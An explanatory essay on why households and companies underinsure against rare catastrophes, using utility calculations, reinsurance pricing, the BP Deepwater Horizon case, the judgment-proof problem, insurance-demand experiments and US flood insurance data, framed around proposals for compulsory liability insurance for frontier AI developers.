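# Why people and companies underinsure against rare catastrophes, and what that means for AI liability insurance

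## What catastrophe insurance does and how much of it makes sense to buy

Catastrophe insurance pays for losses from rare and very large events, such as earthquakes, floods, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents. Many of the people and companies who face such losses carry little or no cover. Governments have responded by holding premiums down, promising to pay the largest losses themselves, and requiring some people and firms to insure. Some scholars, including Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, now propose a similar requirement for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hope that insurers would price the risk of an AI catastrophe and that developers would take more care in order to lower their premiums. Whether that would happen, or whether the earlier failures of catastrophe insurance would recur, depends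 partly on why people and companies go without cover, which is sometimes a reasonable choice.

### The basic terms

An insurance policy exchanges a fixed premium for a promise to pay an uncertain loss. The natural starting point for the premium is the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its yearly probability. A house with a 1 in 200 chance each year of suffering $200,000 of damage has an expected loss of $1,000 a year. An insurer that charged only $1,000 would, on average, have nothing left after paying claims for its staff, claims adjusters or investors, so it adds an amount called the loading. The limit is the most the policy will pay, and an exclusion is a kind of loss it doesn't cover.

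First-party insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own property, while liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes other people for harming them. A family without earthquake cover bears its own loss, but a chemical company without liability cover may leave its neighbours to bear theirs if it cannot pay them itself. "Underinsurance" can therefore mean carrying less cover than would serve the buyer, or less than would pay for the harm the buyer could do to others. A company can be underinsured in the second sense while acting entirely in its own interest.

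All insurers face moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear the loss. Adverse selection arises when buyers know their own risk better than the insurer does. At a single average price, the policy is a bargain for the riskiest buyers but too expensive for the safest, who leave, so the average price has to rise. According to Doherty (1997), in *Corporate Insurance*, company risk managers commonly complain that insurance makes them subsidise competitors who control their losses badly. Insurers address both problems with inspections, deductibles that leave the first part of a loss with the policyholder, and prices based on each policyholder's own risk.

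### What a household should be willing to pay

How much more than $1,000 the owner of that house should be willing to pay depends on how much more a lost dollar hurts once the household is poor. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a level of wellbeing to each level of wealth. They often use the logarithm, which means that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any starting point.

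Suppose the household has total wealth of $400,000, including the $200,000 at risk. Without insurance, its expected utility is

0.995 × ln(400,000) + 0.005 × ln(200,000).

If the household pays a premium P for full cover, its utility is ln(400,000 − P) whatever happens. This equals its expected utility without insurance when 400,000 − P = 400,000 × 0.5^0.005, so P is about $1,384. That is the most the household should pay, and it is only 38% above the expected loss.

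So a household that declines full cover at $2,000 is behaving reasonably. That price is twice the expected payout, and at that rate the household does best to buy no cover at all, not even a smaller policy. At one and a half times the expected payout, it should buy about $66,000 of cover and bear the rest of the loss itself.

These figures depend on the household's risk aversion and wealth. A household twice as averse to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, rather than the 1 that logarithmic utility implies) would pay up to about $1,990, and one three times as averse would pay up to about $2,970. A household with logarithmic utility and $2 million in wealth would pay only up to about $1,053 to insure against the same $200,000 loss, because it could absorb the loss without much change in how it lives.

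No such adjustment explains why a household would refuse cover at $1,000 or less. Any household that dislikes risk at all should accept full cover at that price, if it can find the cash and trusts the insurer to pay. Refusals at subsidised prices are therefore harder to explain, and psychological explanations, such as a habit of treating a small chance as no chance, become important.

Some people refuse insurance because they expect aid after a disaster. Suppose the household expects government aid or charity to cover half of an uninsured loss. Its own loss is then $100,000, and the most it should pay for full cover drops to about $575, well below the fair price. Part of the premium would replace money it expected to receive for free. Economists use the term "charity hazard" when people insure less, or take less care, because they expect aid.

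### Why catastrophe cover costs several times the expected loss

A car insurer can forecast its yearly collision claims closely because one driver's crash has almost nothing to do with another's. Earthquakes and hurricanes produce correlated losses because one event strikes thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that collects $1,000 a year from each of 10,000 houses exposed to the same hazard takes in $10 million a year but could owe $2 billion after a single event. To pay those claims, it needs access to capital, either its own or someone else's, and the people who supply that capital want to be paid for putting it at risk, including in the many years when no disaster happens.

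Suppose an insurer sells policies whose yearly claims follow a skewed pattern loosely based on flood claims in Broward County, Florida, and it must be able to pay its claims in 99 years out of 100. If premiums alone had to supply the money, how many times the expected loss would it have to charge?

| How losses behave | 100 policies | 200 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 1.51 | 1.34 |
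| Slightly correlated (0.04 on average) | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Slightly correlated, and extreme losses tend to coincide | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The same, with a much fatter tail of very large losses | 4.34 | 8.69 |

When losses are independent, a larger insurer can charge less, which is why insurance works. A correlation of 0.04, small enough to miss in a short run of data, removes most of that advantage. When extreme losses tend to happen together, adding policies does not help. When the losses also have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows, doubling the number of policies roughly doubles the required multiple. The exact figures in the last row could change considerably in a new simulation, because a tail this fat has infinite variance.

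The calculation overstates real premiums in one respect. Insurers carry capital over from year to year, so they need to charge only for its use, not for its whole amount. But that charge can still be many times the expected loss. Suppose investors set aside $100 million against a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and want to earn an average of $4 million a year after losses. The expected loss is $1 million, so the premium is $5 million, or five times the expected loss. For a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100,000. Even if the investors accepted $1 million a year, the premium would be $1.1 million, or eleven times the expected loss. The rarer the disaster, the larger the share of the premium that pays for capital that usually goes unused.

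Insurers face the same prices when they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay 90% of an insurer's losses between $450 million and $600 million. NBER's *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (1999) summarises the economist Kenneth Froot's study of USAA, a large American home and car insurer. Froot calculated that USAA had paid 9.1 times the fair premium for its reinsurance, which protected it against smaller catastrophes but left it relatively uncovered against the largest. Records from a big reinsurer for 1970 to 1998 indicated that other insurers did the same. So companies that price risk professionally also buy relatively little cover against their largest losses when it is expensive. In a later version of the study, also called *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (2001), Froot judged the best explanation to be a restricted supply of capital, together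 with the market power of established reinsurers.

Investors can now take on some of this risk directly through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest and lose their value if a defined disaster happens. Their prices show the loading more clearly than household premiums do. StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss* describes a study by Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul of about 250 such bonds, in which the price averaged 2.69 times the expected loss over the long run, and much more for peak risks such as hurricanes in the United States. Cover has since become cheaper. At the end of May 2026, the average spread (the interest paid above the safe rate) was 5.72% against an expected loss of 2.39%, a multiple of about 2.4, according to the trade publication Artemis (2026). That is low by historical standards but still far above the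 1.38 that the household with logarithmic utility could accept. The comparison is rough, because an ordinary home policy also covers kitchen fires, which are cheap to pool, but it suggests that some missing catastrophe cover reflects a sensible response to its price.

### Why a large company may leave its largest losses uninsured

Companies have a further reason to decline coverage. A household has one house, but the shareholders of a large public company usually own stock in many companies, so a refinery fire at one of them barely changes their wealth. They gain little when the company pays a loaded premium to insure against such a loss.

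*Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 2020), written in the early 1990s and since reprinted, applies this reasoning to the oil company BP. Large oil companies had customarily insured against big losses and paid for small ones themselves. BP did the opposite. It insured mainly against smaller losses, because insurers were better than BP at inspecting sites and processing claims, and bore the large ones itself. Few insurers could have covered the large losses anyway, since BP had more money and knew more about oil than they did. Insurers would also have raised BP's premiums after a big loss to recover the money, so the insurance would have worked more like a loan than a transfer of risk.

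About ten years later BP bought only the cover that laws or contracts required, although some of its possible losses exceeded $1 billion. In *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*, the company's insurance manager saw no point in passing risk to "a company that is smaller than we are". BP was an extreme case. Other energy companies kept at least some catastrophe cover, and they had reason to. According to Doherty, an uninsured loss can damage even a firm with diversified shareholders, because it raises the chance of a costly bankruptcy and can force the firm to drop good investments while it pays for repairs. A small firm whose owner has most of his money in the business seems to have much the same reasons to insure as a household.

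The policy was tested on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and began a spill that lasted almost three months. BP's captive, an insurer it owned, had a limit of $700 million and no reinsurance, Insurance Times reported. In June, BP promised a $20 billion fund for claims. The marine insurer Gard later estimated the eventual cost to BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, at more than $70 billion, about a hundred times the captive's limit. At the time of the spill, the most that federal law required an offshore leaseholder to show it could pay was $150 million.

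BP's shareholders bore most of the cost of its choice to go uninsured. By June, the company had lost almost half its market value. People with claims against BP could collect because the company remained solvent. A driller with $2 billion in assets could have caused the same spill, and most of its victims would have gone unpaid.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets loses $30,000 whether he causes $30,000 or $100,000 of harm, so liability gives him no reason to prevent the additional $70,000 of harm. He will take too little care and engage in risky activities that he ought to avoid.

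The same logic applies at a much larger scale. Imagine a firm with assets of $50 billion whose product could, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, cause $500 billion of harm. By spending $100 million a year on safety it could halve that chance to 0.05%. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and this one passes easily:

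- Society gains 0.05% of $500 billion, or $250 million a year.
- The firm gains 0.05% of $50 billion, or $25 million a year, because $50 billion is the most it can lose.

A firm that considers only its own money will not spend $100 million to save $25 million. It also has too little reason to stay out of the business. Without the safety spending, the activity costs other people an expected $500 million a year and the firm only $50 million, so the firm will go ahead if the activity earns it more than $50 million a year.

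The assets a firm needs before the safety spending pays for itself depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm it causes, it would need at least $200 billion. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes nothing if it took proper care, so spending the $100 million removes all its liability and would be worthwhile with assets of $100 billion. Shavell proves that negligence strengthens the incentive in this way in general. The firm in the example has $50 billion, so the spending isn't worthwhile for it under either rule.

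Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk will never voluntarily buy liability insurance, even at a fair price, if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. If a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A person who dislikes risk may still buy, but only above some level of wealth. With a moderate aversion (utility equal to the square root of wealth), that level is about half the possible harm. Households that count on disaster aid reason the same way, except that taxpayers rather than victims bear the uninsured loss. The problem is worst among large companies, because their diversified shareholders leave them close to indifferent to risk, and the firms able to do the most harm beyond their means have the least reason to insure against it.

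An insurance requirement can restore a firm's incentive to reduce risk by making it pay in advance, through its premium, for harm it could not pay for afterwards. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he faces an expected cost of $1,000. If the law makes him carry $500,000 of cover, he pays a fair premium of $5,000, and each 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk saves him $500, compared with $100 without cover. But the requirement also shuts out people who cannot raise the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks.

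The requirement's effect depends on the limit. The $50 billion firm would need about $150 billion of cover, at a fair risk-based price, before the safety spending paid for itself. A $1 billion limit would raise the firm's yearly gain from that spending from $25 million to only $25.5 million. Private insurers have seldom offered anything near $150 billion. Doherty noted that in the 1990s a single company could rarely obtain more than $0.5 billion of cover. The same gap between the cover needed and the cover available affects the limits proposed for AI developers.

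The effect of cover on safety also depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it can, the premium falls when the firm spends on safety. If it cannot, the firm pays the same premium either way, and cover can reduce its spending on safety. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Uninsured, it would have had $200 million at stake and might have paid for extra inspections and better operator training. If it is fully insured and the insurer cannot observe these measures, it has no financial reason to pay for them. In the example of the $50 billion firm, full cover from an insurer that could not see the safety spending would cut the firm's gain from that spending from $25 million a year to zero.

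## Experiments on insuring against unlikely losses

A household that turns down earthquake cover at three times the expected loss may find it too expensive. To learn whether people also refuse cover at a fair price, experimenters set the odds and the premium themselves. Many offer cover against several losses that differ in size and probability but have the same expected cost. Expected utility theory predicts that people will want cover most against the rarest and largest of these losses. For example, the household with $400,000 should pay up to $1,384 to avoid a 1 in 200 chance of losing $200,000, but only about $1,025 to avoid a 1 in 20 chance of losing $20,000, although the expected loss is $1,000 in both cases.

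### The 1977 urns and attempts to repeat them

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic et al., 1977) found that subjects bought more insurance as losses became likelier and smaller, even though the price was always fair. Subjects imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, and they lost points if the ball was blue and they had not bought insurance. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue and the loss was 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls in 1,000 were blue and the loss was 4 points. Insurance always cost 1 point, which was the expected loss for every urn.

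Nobody had anything at stake in the urn game, so the team also built a computer game in which people ran a farm for five hours, chose crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to their results. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) report in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* that players again insured against likely small losses and tended to reject cover against rare large ones.

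Others suspected that the design of the urn game might have affected the results. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980), in *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses*, used money in place of points and found that people gave too much weight to low probabilities and chose more cautiously when a problem mentioned insurance than when it presented the same numbers as a plain gamble. In 1994 Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville changed how the risks were presented. When they asked about each risk separately, in mixed order, subjects preferred to insure the rare large losses. When they listed the risks together in order of probability, as the 1977 team had, between 40% and 60% of subjects bought cover against each risk, with no clear pattern.

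Michael Theil summarised these results in *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000) and ran his own test on 118 students in Vienna. He listed the risks together but stated the odds as losses per thousand and the stakes in money. At a fair price, 59.8% chose insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, 41.9% against a 1 in 20 chance of losing 2,000, and 28.2% against a 1 in 4 chance of losing 400. After pooling his data with three earlier groups, he concluded that the 1977 result came from the use of points and urns, not from grouping the questions.

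That conclusion is shaky because only the 1977 group played for points and only the Vienna group saw odds without urns, so the pooled data cannot separate the effect of either feature from that of anything else peculiar to those students. The results do show that the 1977 preference is easy to reverse, although about 40% of the Vienna students still declined fairly priced cover against the largest loss.

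### Experiments with real money

In 2009 three economists published an experiment that addressed most of these doubts. Subjects first earned money in a general knowledge quiz, with nearly all of them earning $60. They then saw 18 gambles, one at a time and in shuffled order, and decided for each whether to pay for insurance out of their earnings. At the end the experimenters drew one of the 18 at random and played it for real.

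This design removed three possible explanations for the 1977 result. Subjects risked their own money, the order of the gambles could not suggest a pattern, and only one gamble counted, so subjects could not treat the set as a portfolio in which the losses would average out. When the economists held the expected loss and the loading constant, subjects bought more cover against the less likely losses, as the theory predicts. The economists concluded that something other than the rarity of the event must explain low take-up outside the laboratory. However, subjects could lose no more than their $60 of quiz money, so the test may not show how people insure against a loss as large as a house.

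McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had subjects bid for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%, to measure how much each would pay. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the group split: some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. Because a person might reasonably ignore 4 cents, the researchers raised the loss to $40. The split remained, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

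This helps to explain why experiments that only count purchases can disagree. Suppose 60 people in 100 would pay five times the expected loss for cover and the other 40 would pay nothing. An experimenter who offers cover at a price equal to the expected loss will see 60% take-up and an average willingness to pay of three times the expected loss. The experimenter may conclude that people like insuring against rare events, even though 40% would refuse cover at any price. A small change in wording that moves some people between the groups could then reverse the average preference.

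The split also appears when much more money is at stake. In the experiment reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing to insure against a very unlikely large loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, a smaller share of people would pay nothing, and the others offered more.

In *Insurance demand experiments*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2022) paid 1,730 people (378 in a laboratory and 1,352 online) $5 each for typing two passages, then exposed them to a possible loss of $3. Each person faced 12 combinations of price and probability of loss, with probabilities from 5% to 70%, and used a slider to choose any level of cover from none to full. Average cover was about 46% and rose with the probability of loss.

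Here the loss stayed at $3 while its expected cost rose with the probability, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one from 2009. It still conflicts with standard theory, which predicts that cover should look like a worse deal at high probabilities. If the premium is always, say, 1.25 times the expected loss, the mark-up in cents rises in proportion to the probability, while the uncertainty that insurance removes rises more slowly and falls once the loss is more likely than not. At low probabilities, people were also more likely to consider only full cover or none. The online subjects responded less to price and probability than the students did, which is a reason to discount small effects in online studies. In a companion paper, Jaspersen and colleagues tested seventeen models of risk-taking against the same choices and found simple rules of thumb more promising.

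All these subjects knew the odds, or at least had been told that there were odds. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read it and too little when they learn it by watching outcomes. Most homeowners learn about floods and earthquakes by watching outcomes, and most of the time they see no disaster.

### Why someone might ignore a small chance

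People may rationally go without insurance against a rare event because learning its true probability takes time or money. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) models this by assuming that people maximise expected utility but must bear a search cost. A 2001 draft, *Ignoring Disaster*, gives the buyer three options: ignore insurance, search for the probability and the premiums, or buy at once from the first insurer. Searching is worthwhile only if its expected utility, after subtracting the search cost, is higher than that of both alternatives.

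Suppose the household facing a 1 in 200 chance of losing $200,000 can buy only full cover, and thinks the price is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2 times the expected loss. At $1,200 the policy is worth $184 more to the household than it costs, and at $2,000 the household would decline, so searching for the price is worth about $92 a year. If the chance of the loss were 1 in 10,000, searching would be worth less than $2 a year.

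This model predicts that people will neglect the very rarest risks, and that they will buy insurance once someone tells them the odds and the price for free. The 2009 experiment and Theil's fit the second prediction. The zero bids do not, because the subjects who made them already knew everything a search could have told them. The model also does not easily explain neglect of risks like 1 in 200, because a household searches once but benefits repeatedly. Over ten years, the household in the example would gain about $920 from its effort.

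Kunreuther and Pauly therefore also consider a cruder rule, a threshold of concern, under which people treat any probability below some level as zero. The 1977 team had proposed the same idea. They had also suggested that people might rather gamble on a large loss than accept a small certain one, but that preference alone cannot explain why anyone bought fairly priced insurance against the likely losses.

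People who think a loss is less likely than the threshold will refuse cover at any price, so subsidies should achieve little. Anything that lifts the perceived probability over the threshold should have a sudden effect, and one way to raise it is to describe the risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1% yearly chance has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, noted that stretching the horizon this way had worked in the laboratory. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, see it as a simple way to encourage people to buy flood insurance. The 22% is correct, but a buyer who compares it with a single year's premium will overestimate the policy's value, because 25 years of cover costs 25 premiums.

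Several findings support the idea that people ignore risks below some threshold of probability. *Ignoring Disaster* cites one study in which only 22% of subjects asked for probabilities when judging risky managerial decisions, and another in which people rated a chemical plant no safer when its yearly risk fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Kunreuther and Slovic also surveyed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, and found that many knew little about the hazard or the insurance available. Many uninsured owners expected no federal aid, contrary to the charity hazard explanation. People in both the survey and the experiments said they preferred not to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic thought this understandable, because everyone has only a "finite reservoir of concern".

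Worry may also explain why some people overpay. If a buyer pays to stop worrying, the premium she accepts will depend on how frightening the loss seems and hardly at all on its probability. She will overpay for cover against a vivid disaster and may pay even more when nobody can tell her the odds, as buyers did in the experiment with vague probabilities. Worry would explain both the high bids and the zero bids if some people never begin to worry, while a threshold explains only the zeros.

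*Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) gives a wider list of six biases, taken from the pair's earlier book *The Ostrich Paradox*. Each bias has different implications for who will be insured.

| Bias | Tendency | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looking only a short way ahead when weighing costs and benefits | People refuse protection that repays its cost slowly, but accept it if a loan spreads the cost |
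| Amnesia | Forgetting past disasters too quickly | People drop their cover after some quiet years |
| Optimism | Underestimating the chance of a loss | People refuse cover even at fair prices |
| Inertia | Keeping the status quo or the default | More people have cover if they must opt out of it than if they must ask for it |
| Simplification | Attending to only some of the relevant facts | People who notice only the low probability buy nothing, and a worst-case scenario changes their minds |
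| Herding | Copying other people | Cover is common where neighbours have it and rare where they don't |

The urn experiments provide little evidence about four of these, because a subject who makes a single choice in a laboratory has no past disaster to forget, no existing policy to keep, no neighbours to copy and no distant future to neglect. Subjects are also told the odds, which leaves little room for optimism. Simplification fits the split bids best, since some subjects may attend only to the small probability and others only to the loss.

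Experiments with many periods can test amnesia and its opposite, overreaction to a recent loss. In an online experiment by Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), people decided repeatedly whether to insure against a hurricane. They were told the probability and the loss, and that neither would change, so a hurricane gave them no reason to revise their plans. About 63% chose in ways consistent with expected utility theory, but a sizeable number of uninsured people bought cover after suffering a loss. In a separate study, participants were not told the odds, so a disaster did give them information about the risk. They also bought more cover afterwards, but by about as much as the information justified. Buying flood insurance after a flood is therefore not a mistake if the buyer didn't already know the risk.

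### Bicycle theft and floods

Data from actual customers involve larger stakes than laboratory experiments, but give researchers less control over price and risk. Browne, Knoller and Richter (2015), in *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance*, studied policyholders of a German insurer who could add bicycle theft or flood cover to their home insurance. Many more added bicycle theft cover than flood cover, and differences in expected loss did not explain the gap.

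The 1977 team would have expected this, because their subjects tended to see insurance as an investment, and a policy that pays out now and then seems to give a better return than one that probably never will. Other explanations remain possible, because flood cover carries a heavier loading and some customers live where floods are unlikely. Browne and colleagues found only mixed evidence that customers' choices followed their own exposure to either risk. Wealthier customers bought more of both kinds of cover. This fits poorly with the utility benchmark, under which a rich household has less reason to insure a given loss, although rich households may also own more that is worth insuring.

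### Managers and firms

Most of these subjects were students, homeowners or online workers deciding about their own money. Kunreuther and Meyer say that organisations share the six biases but give no measurements for firms. The 22% who asked for probabilities were judging managerial problems, which differs from managing a company.

There is better evidence that expertise doesn't prevent misjudgment. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and all seven ranges missed it.

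Insurers have more practice than any other firms at judging rare losses, yet *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2015) argues that they too neglect a disaster until it happens and then overreact. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, insurers cited their losses to demand higher premiums, without considering how likely another such storm was. But a large loss also uses up an insurer's capital, which makes the remaining capital more valuable and justifies a higher price even if the odds have not changed. It is similarly hard to infer bias from a company's insurance purchases, since a company like BP can have sound reasons to go without cover.

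A manager's interests may differ from the shareholders'. A manager who expects to hold a post for three years has about a 3% chance of seeing a once-in-a-century loss, but the premium will appear in every budget. Declining the cover could therefore benefit the manager even if they judge the odds correctly. An experiment in which people insure only their own money could not detect this incentive.

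## Flood insurance in the United States: who buys it and what the purchase requirement achieved

American homeowners decide each year whether to insure against floods, and for decades one public insurer has sold nearly all the policies. Its records show what people do when they could lose a house, and make it possible to judge a law that requires some owners to buy insurance.

### The National Flood Insurance Program

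Private insurers long regarded floods as uninsurable. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government gave victims substantial relief, and in 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now runs. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners who want flood coverage must buy a separate policy and renew it every year. Private companies sell most of these policies for a fee, but the program sets the prices and pays the claims.

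Towns and counties join the National Flood Insurance Program voluntarily. In return for access to the insurance, they adopt FEMA's flood maps and regulate building in the riskiest areas, for instance by making builders raise the lowest floor of a new house to the height of a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. More than 22,000 communities take part. Policies cover up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents, or up to $500,000 each for a business's building and contents (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, 2025). They exclude landslides, hotel bills during repairs and a business's lost income, and they cover little in a basement.

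FEMA's maps mark "special flood hazard areas", where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%. An owner there must carry flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. These mortgages include loans from federally regulated banks, loans that federal agencies make or guarantee, and loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. A private policy also satisfies the requirement if its coverage is broad enough. Lenders, not FEMA, enforce the rule.

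### How few people have cover

*Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026) reports that 4.5 million federal policies cover 2.4% of the country's properties, while 8.4% face severe or extreme flood risk. Many houses stand on high ground and don't need flood insurance, but even if every federal policy protected a high-risk property, fewer than three in ten of those properties would have federal cover. The actual share is lower. In *Flood Insurance* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 86% of high-risk properties had no policy from the federal program.

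Private insurers fill some of the gap. They had written 643,467 flood policies by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The federal program shrank from 5.5 million policies in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026.

In July 2022 more than a foot of rain fell on parts of eastern Kentucky, and the floods killed more than 40 people. Only 2.1% of properties in the flooded area had flood insurance, although about 47% are at severe or extreme risk. The share with insurance is about the same now. The risk estimate comes from First Street, a private group that models flood risk, so the exact size of the gap depends on its model, but a gap of about 45 percentage points would remain large even if the model overstated the risk considerably.

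### Buying after a flood and dropping the policy later

Kentucky seems to contradict the common observation that people rush to insure after a disaster. The best-known measurement of that rush is Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), which matched every flood policy in the program to the floods for which a president had declared a disaster. The main sample covers communities in 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007, and 92% of those counties had at least one such flood. Gallagher compared each community's policies per person with their level in the year before it flooded, after removing state-wide trends. Whether a town floods in a given year is close to chance, so the difference should be the effect of the flood.

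Take-up rose 8% in the year of the flood, peaked at 9% the year after and then declined. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its level before the flood. The 9% is relative to the existing number of policies, so take-up of 2.1% of properties would rise to about 2.3%, or two more insured properties per thousand. A rise of that size in eastern Kentucky would barely show in a rounded figure.

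The program doesn't raise an owner's premium after a flood, so price can't explain the change in purchases. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about the odds. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used all 50 years of that history and found that their beliefs would have changed too little to produce the jump and the decline. Take-up also rose in towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. That increase was a third as large as in flooded towns and lasted six years, and it was the same size whether or not the two towns had similar flood histories. News coverage seems to have made floods easier to imagine.

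Take-up may have declined because residents forgot the flood or because people who had not experienced it moved in. Gallagher's evidence is mixed. Take-up fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed higher in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contributed to the decline. However, the decline did not differ significantly between counties with many people moving in and counties with few.

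A later study, *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, looked only at places where flood insurance is voluntary. It found that adoption rose 7% in the year after a disaster declaration, but the increase disappeared within five years, and sooner in inland states.

In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) tracked individual policies, which Gallagher could not do, using the program's whole portfolio from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. The median life of policies that began between 2001 and 2006 was two to four years.

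Some of these owners had sold their homes, which ends the policy, but moving accounts for only part of the loss. 27% of the 2001 policies disappeared in their first year, while fewer than one in six people had moved within the past year and the median American household had lived in its home for five to six years. Some families may have dropped the policy to pay for something more urgent, such as health insurance or new tyres.

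Owners who made a small claim in their first year, under 10% of their coverage limit, kept their policies longer than owners who made none. This fits the idea from the urn experiments that people judge insurance as an investment and like to see a return. Owners with very large claims dropped their policies sooner, perhaps because the flood had made the house unlivable or because they thought another flood was unlikely so soon.

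### Refusing cover below its expected cost

A household that drops a policy after three years may be right if the policy is a bad deal. Gallagher puts most premiums at 30% to 40% above the program's own estimate of expected damage. The household in the first section, with $400,000 of wealth, would have paid up to 38% above the expected loss for full cover, so at those prices it could reasonably buy the policy or decline it.

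Wagner (2022), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought flood insurance, even though premiums were only two-thirds of the cost of insuring them. At that price, a homeowner with an expected loss of $1,000 a year could buy full cover for about $667, an offer that even someone indifferent to risk should accept.

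Wagner estimated demand for flood insurance using reforms Congress passed in 2012 and 2014, which raised premiums for some houses, mostly older ones that did not meet modern flood standards, and left premiums for others unchanged. Comparing the two groups before and after the reforms shows how much the price increases reduced the number of owners who bought insurance. According to Healthcare Economist (2025), a blog that summarised the study, only about half of high-risk owners would pay as much for insurance as their own expected payout.

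Wagner also used these price changes to test for adverse selection. If the safest owners had left when prices rose, the average cost of insuring those who stayed would have gone up. Differences in cost came from visible features of the house, such as whether it was built above flood level, and owners did not seem to act on private knowledge of their risk. So adverse selection cannot explain why so many owners go uninsured. This finding may not hold everywhere, since Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found adverse selection in the voluntary part of the market.

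The case for a purchase requirement depends on why people refuse flood insurance, since a refusal based on a correct valuation would be a good reason not to force them to buy it. Wagner's data rule out high premiums as the reason in the zones she studied, but they are equally consistent with misjudged risk, expected aid, a shortage of cash and the bother of arranging a policy. An owner with a large mortgage and little equity might also reason that the bank has more to lose from a flood than he does.

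Price still has some effect. Bradt (2021) estimated that a 10% increase in premiums cuts take-up by about 2.8% outside the mapped areas and 2.1% inside them. At that rate, halving premiums outside the mapped areas would raise take-up there from 2% to only about 2.4%. Responses to actual price reforms have been larger. Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky found that the program's move to prices based on each property's risk, in 2021 and 2022, reduced new policies by 11% to 39% and existing ones by 5% to 13%, with the biggest reductions in poorer areas.

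People who cancel flood insurance may not be responding to price alone. In *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022) followed a group of heavily subsidised policyholders whose premiums went up. About a quarter cancelled, although the policy still cost less than the actuarially fair rate. The cancellations clustered in periods when the press was criticising the reform, so the negative coverage may have prompted some of them.

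### What the maps tell owners

Flood maps determine who must buy insurance, and many owners also use them to judge their own safety. *Mismeasuring Risk* (Mulder 2021) models both uses. When FEMA reclassifies a house as high-risk, its owner learns that floods are more likely than he thought and wants more insurance. Under the program's older pricing, the premium could rise at the same time, so take-up could rise or fall.

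A house with a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding is almost as exposed as one with a 1% chance. But only the owner at 1% has to buy insurance, and the owner at 0.9% may conclude that the government considers the house safe. An error in the map can also exempt an owner whose real risk is far above 1%, and give them the same impression.

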